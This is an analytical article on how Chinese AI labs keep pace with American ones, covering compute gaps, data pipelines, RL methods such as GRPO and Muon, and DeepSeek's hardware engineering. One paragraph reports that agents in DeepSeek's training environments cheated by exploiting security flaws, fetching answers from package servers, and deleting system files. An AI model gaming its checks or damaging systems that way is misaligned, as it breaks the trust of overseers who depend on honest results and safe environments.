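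A lab may train for public benchmarks, which would make its model look more capable than it is. In CAISI's software tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro came much closer to GPT-5.5 on a public benchmark than on a private one, but this may be because the private one is harder and so better at separating strong models from middling ones. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini scored about the same as DeepSeek's model on both, with 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, so the pattern is not unique to Chinese labs.

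Release dates also distort the lag because labs finish their models some time before releasing them. American labs do more safety testing before release, and scaling01 guesses that this hides about another month of the American lead. Companies may also never release their strongest models. The lag also grows between Chinese releases, so measuring it on the day a Chinese model launches gives a shorter lag than the average over the year.

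### The gap in computing

Anthropic's 2025 computing bill was more than ten times those of MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. This is one of the few budget comparisons with figures for both sides, and Epoch AI adds that the gap with OpenAI is even wider. But MiniMax and Zhipu AI are start-ups, and the comparison leaves out Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* relays one estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry. If that is right, a typical Chinese developer has well under a tenth of OpenAI's computing power, because the Chinese total is spread over many companies.

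Estimates for individual training runs are more useful for comparing models. The figures below are from the data Epoch AI published with its May 2026 comparison. Epoch AI labels the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
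| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 141 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

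GPT-5 took 11 to 16 times as much training compute as the Chinese models in the table, and Grok 4 took about a hundred times as much. Yet Kimi K2.5, released less than six months after GPT-5, scored within two points of it. In *GLM-5.3* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, wonders how Chinese labs keep doing this when American companies have such a large lead in resources.

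More recent Chinese models may owe some of their progress to larger training runs. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion parameters for each token, according to Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich großer KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (>150B)*, a comparison of large open-weight models. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion. By the formula C = 6 × N × D, training K3.1 Pro therefore took nearly three times as many operations per token. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, whereas scaling01 thinks the American model Opus 4.8, which K3 beat on many of the tests Moonshot chose, has about 1.5 trillion.

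### Crediting the remainder to software

When two models have similar scores but used very different amounts of training compute, something other than compute must explain the similarity. Researchers usually call it software and measure it as a residual, which is whatever remains after accounting for compute. One method is to fix a level of capability and track how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. Epoch AI gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that used about as much compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a broad knowledge test. Epoch AI estimates, from how test scores rise with compute, that efficiency improves by a factor of two to five each year.

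With few models to compare, this method can produce absurd results. The updated DeepSeek-R1, released three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched it with an eighth of the compute. If both models came from a single line of progress, that would be a gain of about 4,000-fold a year. Working from an estimate of the compute used, Epoch AI found that GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, released a month earlier, with a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the gain would be more than 200-million-fold a year.

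The alternative is to fit an equation to many models at once. In its simplest form it is

capability = a + b × log(C) + c × t

where C is training compute and t is the release date in years. The coefficient b measures how much capability rises with more compute, and c how much it rises each year with compute held constant. Dividing c by b gives the logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain. The method does not observe data or algorithms at all. Whatever improves with time and is not in the compute estimate ends up in c.

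Epoch AI's best guess, given in an essay by Anson Ho, is tenfold a year (80% range twofold to fiftyfold). The published estimates behind it include 3, 6, 16 and 20 times a year, most with very wide error ranges. Ho and colleagues obtained 6 with their main method and 20 with ordinary least squares, a standard way of fitting a line. None of the estimates fully covers post-training, because labs publish too little about how much compute they use for it.

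Parker Whitfill, a co-author of one of the estimates of threefold a year, has criticised a more basic assumption. In one of his papers, Ho let software quality depend only on the date, so that all labs had equally good software at any given time. The table suggests otherwise. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came out within two weeks of each other and used almost the same compute, but Alibaba's model scored five points higher. (Their error ranges overlap, and gpt-oss was not OpenAI's best model.)

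Differences between labs can bias the result in either direction. Grok 4 used about a hundred times as much compute as the Qwen3 model from the same month and scored less than two points higher. If an equation assumes that both labs had equally good software, compute appears to hardly help, so the estimate of b is too low and the estimate of the yearly software gain is far too high. Ho suspects that xAI simply used its compute inefficiently. The bias runs the other way if the labs with the most compute also have the best methods, because the equation then attributes the methods' gains to compute. Whitfill argued that the true rate of growth might be as much as nine times slower than in Ho's paper, which Ho calls potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

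The flaw is especially serious for comparisons between China and the United States, because the equation assumes that Chinese labs do not have better software than American ones, which is what the comparison is supposed to test. Following a single lab over time avoids the problem. Between May and December 2025, DeepSeek's ECI score rose from 142 to 146 while its training compute rose by about 5%. The error ranges overlap here too, but if the rise is real, the added compute explains almost none of it.

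### What the residual contains

The lag and the compute gap can be combined to estimate how much better a follower's software would have to be. If the leader has R times the follower's training compute, the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, and the lag is L years, then the follower's software must be

R ÷ G^L

times as efficient as the leader's. With a tenfold compute gap and a seven-month lag, this comes to 2.6 if G is 10. It comes to 6.7 if G is 2, and to almost exactly 1 if G is 50. Ho's range for software progress therefore allows anything from no Chinese advantage at all to a nearly sevenfold one. These sums also assume that the leader's training compute stays constant. If it grows, G is larger and the follower needs less of an advantage.

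Even if the figure of 2.6 were firm, it could come from better data, better algorithms or distillation. Distillation could produce it because the usual count of training compute leaves out the teacher model. Epoch AI guesses that distillation alone narrows a tenfold gap severalfold, which would be enough to account for the figure. Training aimed at benchmarks also raises the residual, because the calculation measures capability by benchmark scores.

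Low-level engineering mostly disappears from the residual. Higher utilisation lets a lab train a larger model or use more text on the same chips, and an analyst who calculates compute from parameters and tokens will count the extra operations as compute rather than better software. An analyst who starts from the number of chips and the length of the run has to guess the utilisation, as Epoch AI did when it assumed 30% for a protein-structure model called RoseTTAFold. If the true figure was 45%, the compute estimate is a third too low, and the engineers' work is counted as better software. A low residual therefore does not rule out important hardware engineering, and a high one may reflect that engineering rather than better data or algorithms.

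Uneven results across tasks are ambiguous evidence of distillation. The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's weak cybersecurity results support the accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. Copying a model's answers on some kinds of task might well leave a lab's own model weaker on others, but a lab that focused its own reinforcement learning on coding and office work would get the same pattern. Lambert, in Interconnects, attributes K3 to good execution across data, algorithms, model design and training environments.

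A steady lag also has several possible causes. Both countries' computing could be growing at similar rates, with equally good methods. Or the compute gap could be widening while Chinese software improves faster, and Epoch AI finds that the gap in training compute has grown somewhat. Copying published methods or a model's outputs also produces a delay, because the copier cannot begin until the original exists. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that learned all of a rival's methods on release day would still need a new training run of perhaps three months, during which the rival would move further ahead.

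For the same reason, the lag is a poor measure of whether export controls work. A constant lag could occur if the controls had no effect and the lag reflected the time Chinese labs need to copy, or if the controls had a large effect and the labs would otherwise have caught up. To tell these cases apart, analysts need to know what the lag would have been with more chips, which they can't learn from comparing released models.

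## What Chinese labs report about data and training methods

Chinese labs have the corpora and training recipes that outsiders lack, and several publish long technical reports when they release a model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) states that DeepSeek introduced no new algorithms in post-training, and that better tasks and data account for "essentially all" of the gains from that stage. DeepSeek published no experiment that tests this claim, but it does describe how it makes the data, as Moonshot AI does for its Kimi models.

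### From web crawl to training corpus

DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens of text and images, compared with 32 trillion for its predecessor, V4-Flash. A corpus of this size starts as a web crawl, and much of the early work is filtering. For V4, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the team removed pages generated in bulk from templates to avoid model collapse, the decline in quality that can follow when models train on machine-made text. For V4.1-Flash, they also removed poor machine translations and the output of weaker language models. They regard such text as hidden duplication because it mostly rewords what the corpus already contains, and they think it may do harm in a long training run.

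Filtering costs money too, so DeepSeek runs the cheap filters first. To collect documents that combine text and pictures, its pipeline applies simple rules, removes duplicates and scores the text before downloading any images. It then fetches images for the remaining documents and filters them again. Finally, a small vision model, SmolVLM, grades what is left. The team had also noticed that its crawler was biased towards pages consisting mainly of text, so it rebuilt the crawl from Common Crawl.

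The lab must then decide how much of each kind of material to use. DeepSeek's researchers say that small experiments mostly reveal the quality of individual documents, and that they now pay more attention to how different corpora complement one another. They test this on a "scaling ladder", a series of progressively larger models trained on more and more data. That is sensible if the best filter changes with scale, as Apple's experiments suggest, but it takes more computing than testing only small models. The only proportion DeepSeek gives is seven text-only tokens for every multimodal one. For V4, the team kept mathematics and code central and looked especially for long documents such as scientific papers. Partway through training, it added records of models carrying out tasks.

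For *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot held the total number of tokens fixed and varied both when images entered training and how large a share of the data they made up. A small share from the beginning worked better than a large share near the end. DeepSeek also mixes in images from the start of pre-training.

### Rewriting scarce text

Accurate, fact-dense text is scarce. A lab can train on it several times, but the model learns less from each successive pass and begins to memorise the wording. This overfitting is a particular problem for labs that rely on mixture-of-experts models. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), a study of networks that use up to a billion parameters per token, found that such models overfit more to repeated data than ordinary ones do.

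Moonshot's solution, described in *Kimi K2* (2025), is to have a language model rewrite the text. The pipeline splits a long document into pieces, and the model rephrases them in order, using the earlier text as context to keep the result coherent. The prompts vary the style and point of view. After joining the pieces, the pipeline compares the new passage's meaning with the original's to catch errors.

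To see whether this helped, Moonshot trained an early version of K2 further in three ways and tested each result on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| What the model read | Correct answers on SimpleQA |
|---|---|
| The original text, ten times | 23.76% |
| One rewritten version, ten times | 27.39% |
| Ten rewritten versions, once each | 28.94% |

The model passed over its material ten times in each case, so the comparison isolates the effect of the data fairly well. Variety of wording seems to account for the smaller part of the total gain of 5.2 percentage points, although the experiments with Canon layers had pointed to it. In the second case the model still read the same words ten times, yet it gained 3.6 points. Rewritten text may simply be easier to learn from than encyclopedia prose. The rewriting model, which Moonshot doesn't name, may also have added some knowledge, although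 checking the rewrites against the original should limit that.

The test measures only factual recall, and Moonshot gives no error ranges. Moonshot says it saw similar results on other large collections of knowledge but did not publish the numbers. It rewrote each collection at most twice for the final corpus, so K2's training data probably had less variety than the best case in the table.

Moonshot rewrote good mathematics documents in the style of study notes, a method from an earlier project called SwallowMath, and translated mathematics material from other languages into English. It reports no scores for either step. It warns that synthetic text can introduce factual mistakes and that using it at larger scale is still a research problem.

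DeepSeek has been more cautious than Moonshot about synthetic text in pre-training. It objects that machine-made text rewords existing information. That objection could also apply to Moonshot's method, though Moonshot chooses its sources and checks the results. DeepSeek says it is only exploring ways to use models to improve the corpus, as groundwork for synthetic data later. For images, it decided against large-scale synthesis and used web material in its original form. For code, it added newer repositories, recent changes to existing ones and a wider range of programming languages. The two labs use different data recipes, so their success can't be evidence for a single "Chinese" one.

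### Tasks with automatic checks

The web contains few complete records of someone working through a long task with software tools, so the labs create tasks to teach models this skill. For K2, Moonshot generated tools, agents to use them, and tasks for the agents to do, partly in simulations and partly in real software. It used these to produce demonstrations of successful tool use.

A year later, DeepSeek had automated much more of the process. The company defines a task as a problem, an environment to solve it in and a system for checking the solution. A good task is hard enough to be worth attempting and has no serious errors in any of the three parts. DeepSeek trains its models to write better tasks by rewarding them for both qualities.

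Its coding tasks come from popular public repositories on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and from work sessions of employees and outside partners in which the model struggled or the task was complex. The pipeline turns them into training material as follows:

1. An agent checks that the project runs in an isolated container and that a program can test the result. It chooses a starting point in the project's history, designs a substantial change and lists what the tests should check. Some tests must fail before the change and pass afterwards, and others must pass both times, to show that nothing else broke.
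2. Another agent installs the software, writes the tests and the task description, and deletes any traces of the solution.
3. Several agents attempt the task.
4. An inspecting agent reads their attempts and looks for factual errors, tests that don't match the description, and ways to cheat.
5. If it finds a problem, a repair agent fixes the task, makes it harder or easier where necessary, and sends it back for checking.

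To train its model for office work, DeepSeek builds imitations of business software that accept the same inputs and return the same kinds of output. It bases them on usage data that employees and partners volunteered. When employees report a failure, the pipeline can recreate the situation for the model to train on.

For tasks with no simple right answer, DeepSeek wrote scoring guides and had V4 grade attempts against them, while also training it to grade better. DeepSeek says this needed only a small set of human annotations. Moonshot similarly had K2 judge its own answers.

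A model can learn to cheat instead of learning to program if its training environment checks its work poorly. During training, DeepSeek's agents exploited recently published security flaws and found answers on servers that distribute software packages. Others deleted system files and crashed their own environments, which DeepSeek now counts as failed attempts. Labs must make cheating harder than solving the problem, so much of the work of building environments involves security.

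V4.1-Flash needed millions of simultaneous sandboxes, the isolated environments in which agents run. Moonshot created 51.2 million while training and evaluating Kimi K3, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary. DeepSeek runs its sandboxes outside the pool of AI chips it uses for training. It raised the number each server could hold from about 1,000 to more than 2,500 by dividing up the servers differently. But generating the model's answers still requires AI chips, and each attempt at a long task can run to many thousands of tokens.

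On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, DeepSeek's V4-Flash solved 54.4% of the tasks and V4.1-Flash solved 74.2%. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, the score rose from 7.6% to 30.0%. New post-training algorithms are an unlikely explanation, because DeepSeek kept them essentially unchanged. But the two models also differ in design, size and pre-training data. DeepSeek also increased the amount of reinforcement learning, and its charts show scores rising with the compute used for it. The new tasks may have made that extra compute useful, since a model soon stops learning from tasks it can already do. In that case, the contribution of data can't be separated from that of compute.

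### Scoring answers against one another

In reinforcement learning, a correct answer should change the model more when the model rarely gets that question right, so the raw score alone is a poor guide to how much the model should change. PPO, the older standard method, therefore trains a second model, the critic, to predict the score, and rewards answers that beat the prediction. The critic is often as large as the model being trained, so it uses a lot of memory and computing.

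DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, needs no critic. The model answers the same question several times, and the group's average score serves as the prediction:

advantage = score − average score of the group

The advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages an answer. Suppose the model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. With 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer −0.25, so training pushes firmly towards the two successes and slightly away from the six failures. If seven of the eight attempts had succeeded, each success would have earned only 0.125 and the one failure −0.875. (The original version, from 2024, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the first case that gives about 1.73 and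 −0.58.)

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and the lab has used computing power on eight answers that contribute nothing to training. This is one reason DeepSeek's pipeline adjusts the difficulty of its tasks. The method also replaces one demand on computing resources with another, since the model must produce a whole group of answers to each question, though these answers are also useful for training.

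For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek used the same comparison to teach the model to control the length of its reasoning. Each prompt contains an effort level from 1 to 100, and the training program subtracts points for length, more heavily at low effort. It compares answers only with others at the same effort level. Raising the effort from 25 to 100 increased the average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3%. Settings between 60 and 80 gave most of the benefit of the maximum with less than half the tokens. This saves computing power mainly when people use the model, which leaves more of a lab's chips for other work.

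DeepSeek also changed the step after reinforcement learning, in which it combines separate specialists, for example in mathematics, coding and tool use, into one model. For V4, it replaced V3.2's mixed round of reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. The final model writes an answer, and the relevant specialist, acting as its teacher, assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. Training then moves the final model's probabilities closer to the teacher's. The model gets guidance at every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives it one score for an entire answer. V4.1-Flash learned from more than 40 such teachers and Kimi K3 from nine. This is distillation in the strict sense, and the teachers are the labs' own models, so "distillation" in a Chinese technical report does not necessarily mean copying an American model.

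Long tasks also waste chip time, because some attempts finish hours before others, leaving chips idle until the slowest is done. DeepSeek now starts new attempts as soon as enough old ones finish. When it has gathered enough results, it interrupts the remaining attempts mid-answer, updates the model and then resumes them. This raises utilisation in the compute accounting. Because short answers finish first, the model could learn to be needlessly brief, so the system can limit how many tasks it runs from each source and discard some early results.

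### Muon and the value of a token

An optimiser is the rule that turns the correction calculated for each parameter into an actual change. For years the usual choice was AdamW, which sets the size of the change separately for each parameter. Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on a whole matrix of parameters at once. The correction for a matrix combines many independent directions of change, and a few are often much stronger than the others. Muon makes them all about equally strong, so the model also learns from the weaker ones.

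Calculating the directions exactly would be slow, so Muon uses repeated multiplication, which AI chips do well. In the version for DeepSeek V4, each of the first eight rounds changes the strength s of every direction to

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

If two directions start with strengths of 0.9 and 0.1, their strengths are about 0.82 and 0.34 after one round, and 0.95 and 0.99 after two. The strengths then fluctuate around 1 until two final rounds with gentler coefficients settle them there.

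*Kimi K2* reports that Muon substantially outperforms AdamW with the same compute, model size and data, citing experiments on Moonshot's earlier Moonlight model. If the gain is twofold, as the reply to Byrnes put it, training K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with Muon was equivalent to training it on 31 trillion with AdamW. Training on fewer tokens also takes less compute, so the saving helps a lab that is short of both chips and good text.

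Moonshot first had to make Muon stable at this scale. In a trial with a smaller model, the attention scores, which determine how much weight the model gives one token when processing another, quickly grew past 1,000, a level that can destabilize training. Moonshot's fix, QK-Clip, tracks the largest score in each part of the attention mechanism and, when it exceeds 100, shrinks the two matrices that produce it. For a score of 400, it halves each matrix, which cuts their product to a quarter. Moonshot reports that K2 then completed training without a loss spike, a sudden worsening of the model's predictions.

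Such spikes waste computing because engineers have to go back to a saved copy of the model and repeat the work. DeepSeek had spikes while training V4, and they recurred even after it went back. It traced them to extreme values in the expert layers. DeepSeek capped those values and also chose experts using a slightly older copy of the parameters. The second method makes training about 20% slower while it is on, so the system turns it on only after a spike.

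Muon's advantage may not carry over to every stage of training. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that training agents with Muon stayed stable at larger step sizes than with AdamW, but that careful tuning of AdamW narrowed the difference. Scaling Muon's updates to match the typical size of AdamW's eliminated the advantage. Moonshot and DeepSeek both use this kind of scaling. Because the result concerns reinforcement learning, it does not contradict Moonshot's finding about pre-training, but it shows how much such comparisons depend on the settings.

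GRPO and Muon are both public, so neither gives Chinese labs a lasting advantage over American ones.

### Where the reports stop short

DeepSeek's figures for its base models, before any post-training, show how hard it is to infer from a lab's report what caused a model to improve. The compute figures below are rough estimates from the formula C = 6 × N × D, which leaves out some of the work of processing long texts and images. For V4.1-Flash, N is the 16 billion parameters that a token passes through in the full network.

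| Base model | Parameters per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | SimpleQA-Verified (factual recall) | HumanEval (short programs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 68.3 | 30.1 | 69.5 |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 73.5 | 55.2 | 76.8 |
| V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 74.1 | 42.3 | 79.4 |

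V4.1-Flash beat V4-Pro on two of these tests with less than half the compute. DeepSeek calls its performance "fully on par" and says the results reflect substantial improvements in data curation. But V4-Pro scored higher on 12 of the 16 text benchmarks DeepSeek published for both, and led by 13 points on factual recall, where a larger model has more room to store facts. V4.1-Flash also did best throughout DeepSeek's tests of how well the models predict private text, including the company's own documents and code. More recent code in the training corpus could help with that test in particular.

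Data may not explain all of V4.1-Flash's clear improvements over V4-Flash, because DeepSeek also replaced much of the attention design, added a large memory component and nearly doubled the total number of parameters. It has published no results for the new design trained on the old corpus. When V4-Flash earlier beat the larger V3.2 on 17 of 24 benchmarks, DeepSeek's researchers credited architecture, data quality and training methods together.

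Moonshot has given two different explanations for the efficiency gain in its latest model, K3. In the launch announcement, Kimi (2026), the Moonshot team behind K3, reported that the model turned computing into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, and attributed this to changes in design "together with refined training and data recipes". Its model card, a short description that accompanies the downloadable files, gives the same figure but mentions only the design.

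K3 appeared a year after K2, so the 2.5-fold gain is near the bottom of Epoch AI's range for software progress, which is twofold to fiftyfold a year. The 2.5-fold figure may cover only pre-training, which would leave out the generated tasks that DeepSeek considers very important. K3 uses more than three times as many parameters per token as K2, so larger training runs probably also contributed to the progress.

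Zhipu AI's *GLM-5* (2026) compares the finished model with its predecessor and with five rivals from China and the United States. These comparisons show that the model improved, but not why.

The labs are more exact about model design than about data. In *Kimi K2*, Moonshot calculates that choosing each token's experts from a larger pool cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 1.69. For its rewritten training text, it reports only the rise in SimpleQA scores, so readers can't tell which change saved more compute. The labs also choose which tests to publish and have little reason to include failed ideas.

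The labs release their models' parameters but keep the training corpora private, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. None of these reports divides the total improvement between data, algorithms and hardware. The labs may not know the split themselves, because measuring it would require companies short of chips to use them for several full-size training runs that produced no new model.

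## What Chinese labs report about hardware engineering

Outsiders can check a lab's hardware engineering more easily than its data work. If the lab publishes its model's size, the number of training tokens and the chip-hours used, anyone can calculate how fast its chips ran. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives all three for V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. In May 2025, a group of DeepSeek engineers explained how the hardware had shaped the model in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025).

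### Slow links between chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia made the H800 for China by modifying its H100 to satisfy the first US export controls. H800s do the arithmetic of AI training as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. The eight chips in each server communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, which Nvidia slowed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, or 200 in each direction. DeepSeek could use about 160 of that 200. Between servers, each chip had a network link of 50 gigabytes per second, or about 40 in practice.

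A mixture-of-experts model puts a heavy load on these links. Most layers of V3 have 256 experts, which DeepSeek spread over 64 chips in eight servers. Each token goes to eight experts, and the results then travel back. DeepSeek found that this traffic took about as long as the calculations, so the chips would have spent about half their time waiting if they had done one after the other.

DeepSeek's main response was to have the chips calculate and transfer data at the same time. Its scheduling method, DualPipe, pairs a batch of text passing forward through the network, to make predictions, with one passing backward, to work out corrections. The chips calculate on one batch while the other's tokens are in transit. V3's layers are split across 16 groups of chips, which wait for one another at the start and end of each training step. DualPipe shortened these idle periods but did not eliminate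 them. Zhao and colleagues measured them at about two seconds of each 20-second step.

Moving tokens between chips also uses some of their processing capacity. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the H800's 132 processing units, about 15%, for communication. Its engineers wrote part of the code in PTX, a language close to the chip's own instructions, so that communication would interfere less with calculations on the other units.

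DeepSeek also changed the model to suit the network. If a token's eight experts were in eight different servers, the token would have to cross the slow network between servers eight times. V3 therefore sends each token to at most four servers. The token crosses the network once per server, and the faster NVLink connections inside the server carry it to the right chips. This halves the worst-case traffic, but the model can't always use the eight experts that suit a token best. DeepSeek dropped the limit in V4, after redesigning how it divides the model among chips, which suggests that the limit was mainly there because of the hardware.

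Tensor parallelism, a common way to fit a large model into memory, splits single matrices across several chips and sends a lot of data between them over NVLink. DeepSeek avoided it in training by reducing memory use. The chips recalculated some intermediate results that took little compute instead of storing them, and stored others in formats with fewer bits.

Zhao and colleagues designed a number format that compressed the traffic more accurately than the usual 8-bit formats, but they did not use it because the H800 was too slow at converting to and from it. They estimated that the conversion could add 50% to 100% overhead.

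### Latent attention

When a model writes an answer, it stores information about every earlier token in a key-value cache so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. In the original form of attention, every layer stores two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value, for each of its "heads". V3 has 128 heads, and each key and value would contain 128 numbers, so this form of attention would require it to store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer.

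DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores a compressed version of 512 numbers, plus 64 that encode the token's position. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, the cache for one token takes up

(512 + 64) × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes

The model uses learned matrices to reconstruct what it needs, so it does more arithmetic but uses less memory. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which saves space by sharing keys and values among attention heads, needs 516,096 bytes of cache per token. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the model's cache takes up 9 gigabytes and Llama's takes up 66 gigabytes. An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

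Of DeepSeek's techniques, this one has the least to do with export controls, because every AI chip has limited memory. It saves little in pre-training, when the model processes whole passages at once and doesn't need such a cache. It helps mainly in inference, the running of a finished model, and in reinforcement learning, where the model has to write large numbers of answers.

### Calculating in 8 bits

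For V3's largest matrix multiplications, DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers, which the H800 can multiply twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The format has one bit for the sign, four for the scale and three for the digits, so it can represent only a few different values. Engineers usually multiply a whole table of numbers by a common factor so that the largest one fits. A single extreme value can then push the others so close to zero that the format can't distinguish them. DeepSeek used a separate factor for each group of 128 intermediate results and each block of 128 by 128 parameters, so an extreme value affected only the others in its group or block.

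The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits of precision in the running total when it adds up 8-bit products. In a DeepSeek test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. The engineers therefore moved the total to more precise circuits after every 128 products and continued the addition there in 32 bits. They kept attention, expert routing and a few other sensitive steps in formats with more than 8 bits.

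DeepSeek tested this method on two smaller models, training each on about a trillion tokens. The loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit arithmetic. The company does not report how much time the 8-bit format saved in the full run, but the speedup must be less than twofold. The format also halved the amount of token data sent to the experts, but not the amount sent back.

### How fast the chips ran

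V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million chip-hours. The formula C = 6 × N × D gives the training compute:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The chip-hours equal 9.59 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, so each chip averaged about 343 trillion operations per second. This is a utilisation of 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion.

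The figures for chip-hours, tokens and training speed are consistent. On 2,048 chips, 2.664 million chip-hours amount to 54 days. Zhao and colleagues measured 272.8 billion tokens a day on the same number of chips, and processing 14.8 trillion tokens at that rate also takes 54 days.

Zhao and colleagues put utilisation at 39%. This is higher than the simple formula gives because they include the arithmetic of comparing tokens with one another, which raises the count from 222 billion operations per token to about 250 billion. Their other figure, 44%, also includes comparisons with later tokens, which the model does not use.

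All these percentages are relative to the 16-bit peak. Most of V3's multiplication ran in 8 bits, for which the peak is twice as high, and utilisation relative to that peak was only about 20%. *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), from the University of Virginia policy institute NSDPI, is therefore wrong to say that DeepSeek ran its cluster at or near maximum speed. It also says that V3 ran mostly on Nvidia's older A100 chips, although it notes that A100s don't support 8-bit arithmetic.

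NSDPI's later paper, *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), is more careful. It calculates that DeepSeek's methods could achieve the reported efficiency on 2,048 H800s. It finds no technical evidence that the company evaded export controls, but cannot confirm which chips DeepSeek used. The utilisation calculation cannot identify the chips either, because the H100 and H800 have the same peak speed. It shows only that the stated chip-hours were enough to train the stated model on the stated corpus.

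The design of V3 is better evidence of which chips DeepSeek used. The analyst Ben Thompson has pointed out that many of DeepSeek's improvements are ideal for chips with slow links. For example, V3 limits how many servers each token can be sent to, which a lab training on H100s would have had less reason to do. DeepSeek therefore probably used H800s for V3, though it may have had other chips for other work.

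### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.576 million is the run's 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training accounts for $5.328 million, training on longer texts for $238,000 and post-training for $10,000. Gregory Allen's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published by CSIS, says that the figure omits post-training, but DeepSeek's table includes it.

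The figure leaves out earlier research and experiments on model design, algorithms and data, as DeepSeek stated when it published the number. It also leaves out wages and the price of buying the chips. SemiAnalysis, which CSIS cites, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.63 billion on AI servers. That estimate covers the purchase of a stock of machines that can do many runs, whereas DeepSeek's figure is the rental value of a single run.

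The smaller number can still be useful for comparing training runs. If DeepSeek's chips had run at half the speed, V3 would have cost about $11 million. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that uses all its parameters for every token, needs 2,448 billion operations per token, nearly ten times as many as V3. V3's sparse design therefore lowered its cost more than any plausible improvement in how fast the chips ran.

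### DeepSeek V4 and long texts

By 2026 DeepSeek's priority had shifted to long texts, which agents produce as they work through a task. In ordinary attention, each new token requires a comparison with every earlier one, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two kinds of layers that reduce this work:

- Compressed Sparse Attention merges the cache for every four tokens into one entry. A small, fast scoring step then picks the most relevant entries, up to 1,024 of them in V4-Pro, and the model attends only to those.
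- Heavily Compressed Attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all of the entries.

In a text of a million tokens, the first kind of layer selects its 1,024 entries from 250,000, while the second uses about 7,800. Both also use the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent text tends to matter most.

At that length, V4-Pro performs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and its cache is 10% of the size, although it uses more parameters per token. DeepSeek puts the cache at about 2% of the size needed by a common attention design. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes compressing the cache further to make long agent tasks cheaper to run.

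The savings are much smaller in pre-training, which mostly uses shorter texts. V3 trained mainly on passages of about 4,000 tokens, and comparisons between tokens made up only about 11% of its arithmetic, so even removing them entirely could not have saved more than that. V4 also starts with passages of 4,000 tokens, and DeepSeek turns on sparse attention only when passages reach 64,000 tokens.

DeepSeek also improved how it overlaps communication with computation. For V4, its engineers divide the experts into small groups, or waves. While the chips compute one wave, they receive the tokens for the next and send out the results of the last. This made inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as with well-optimised code that handles these steps separately, and up to 1.96 times as fast in cases such as generating answers for reinforcement learning.

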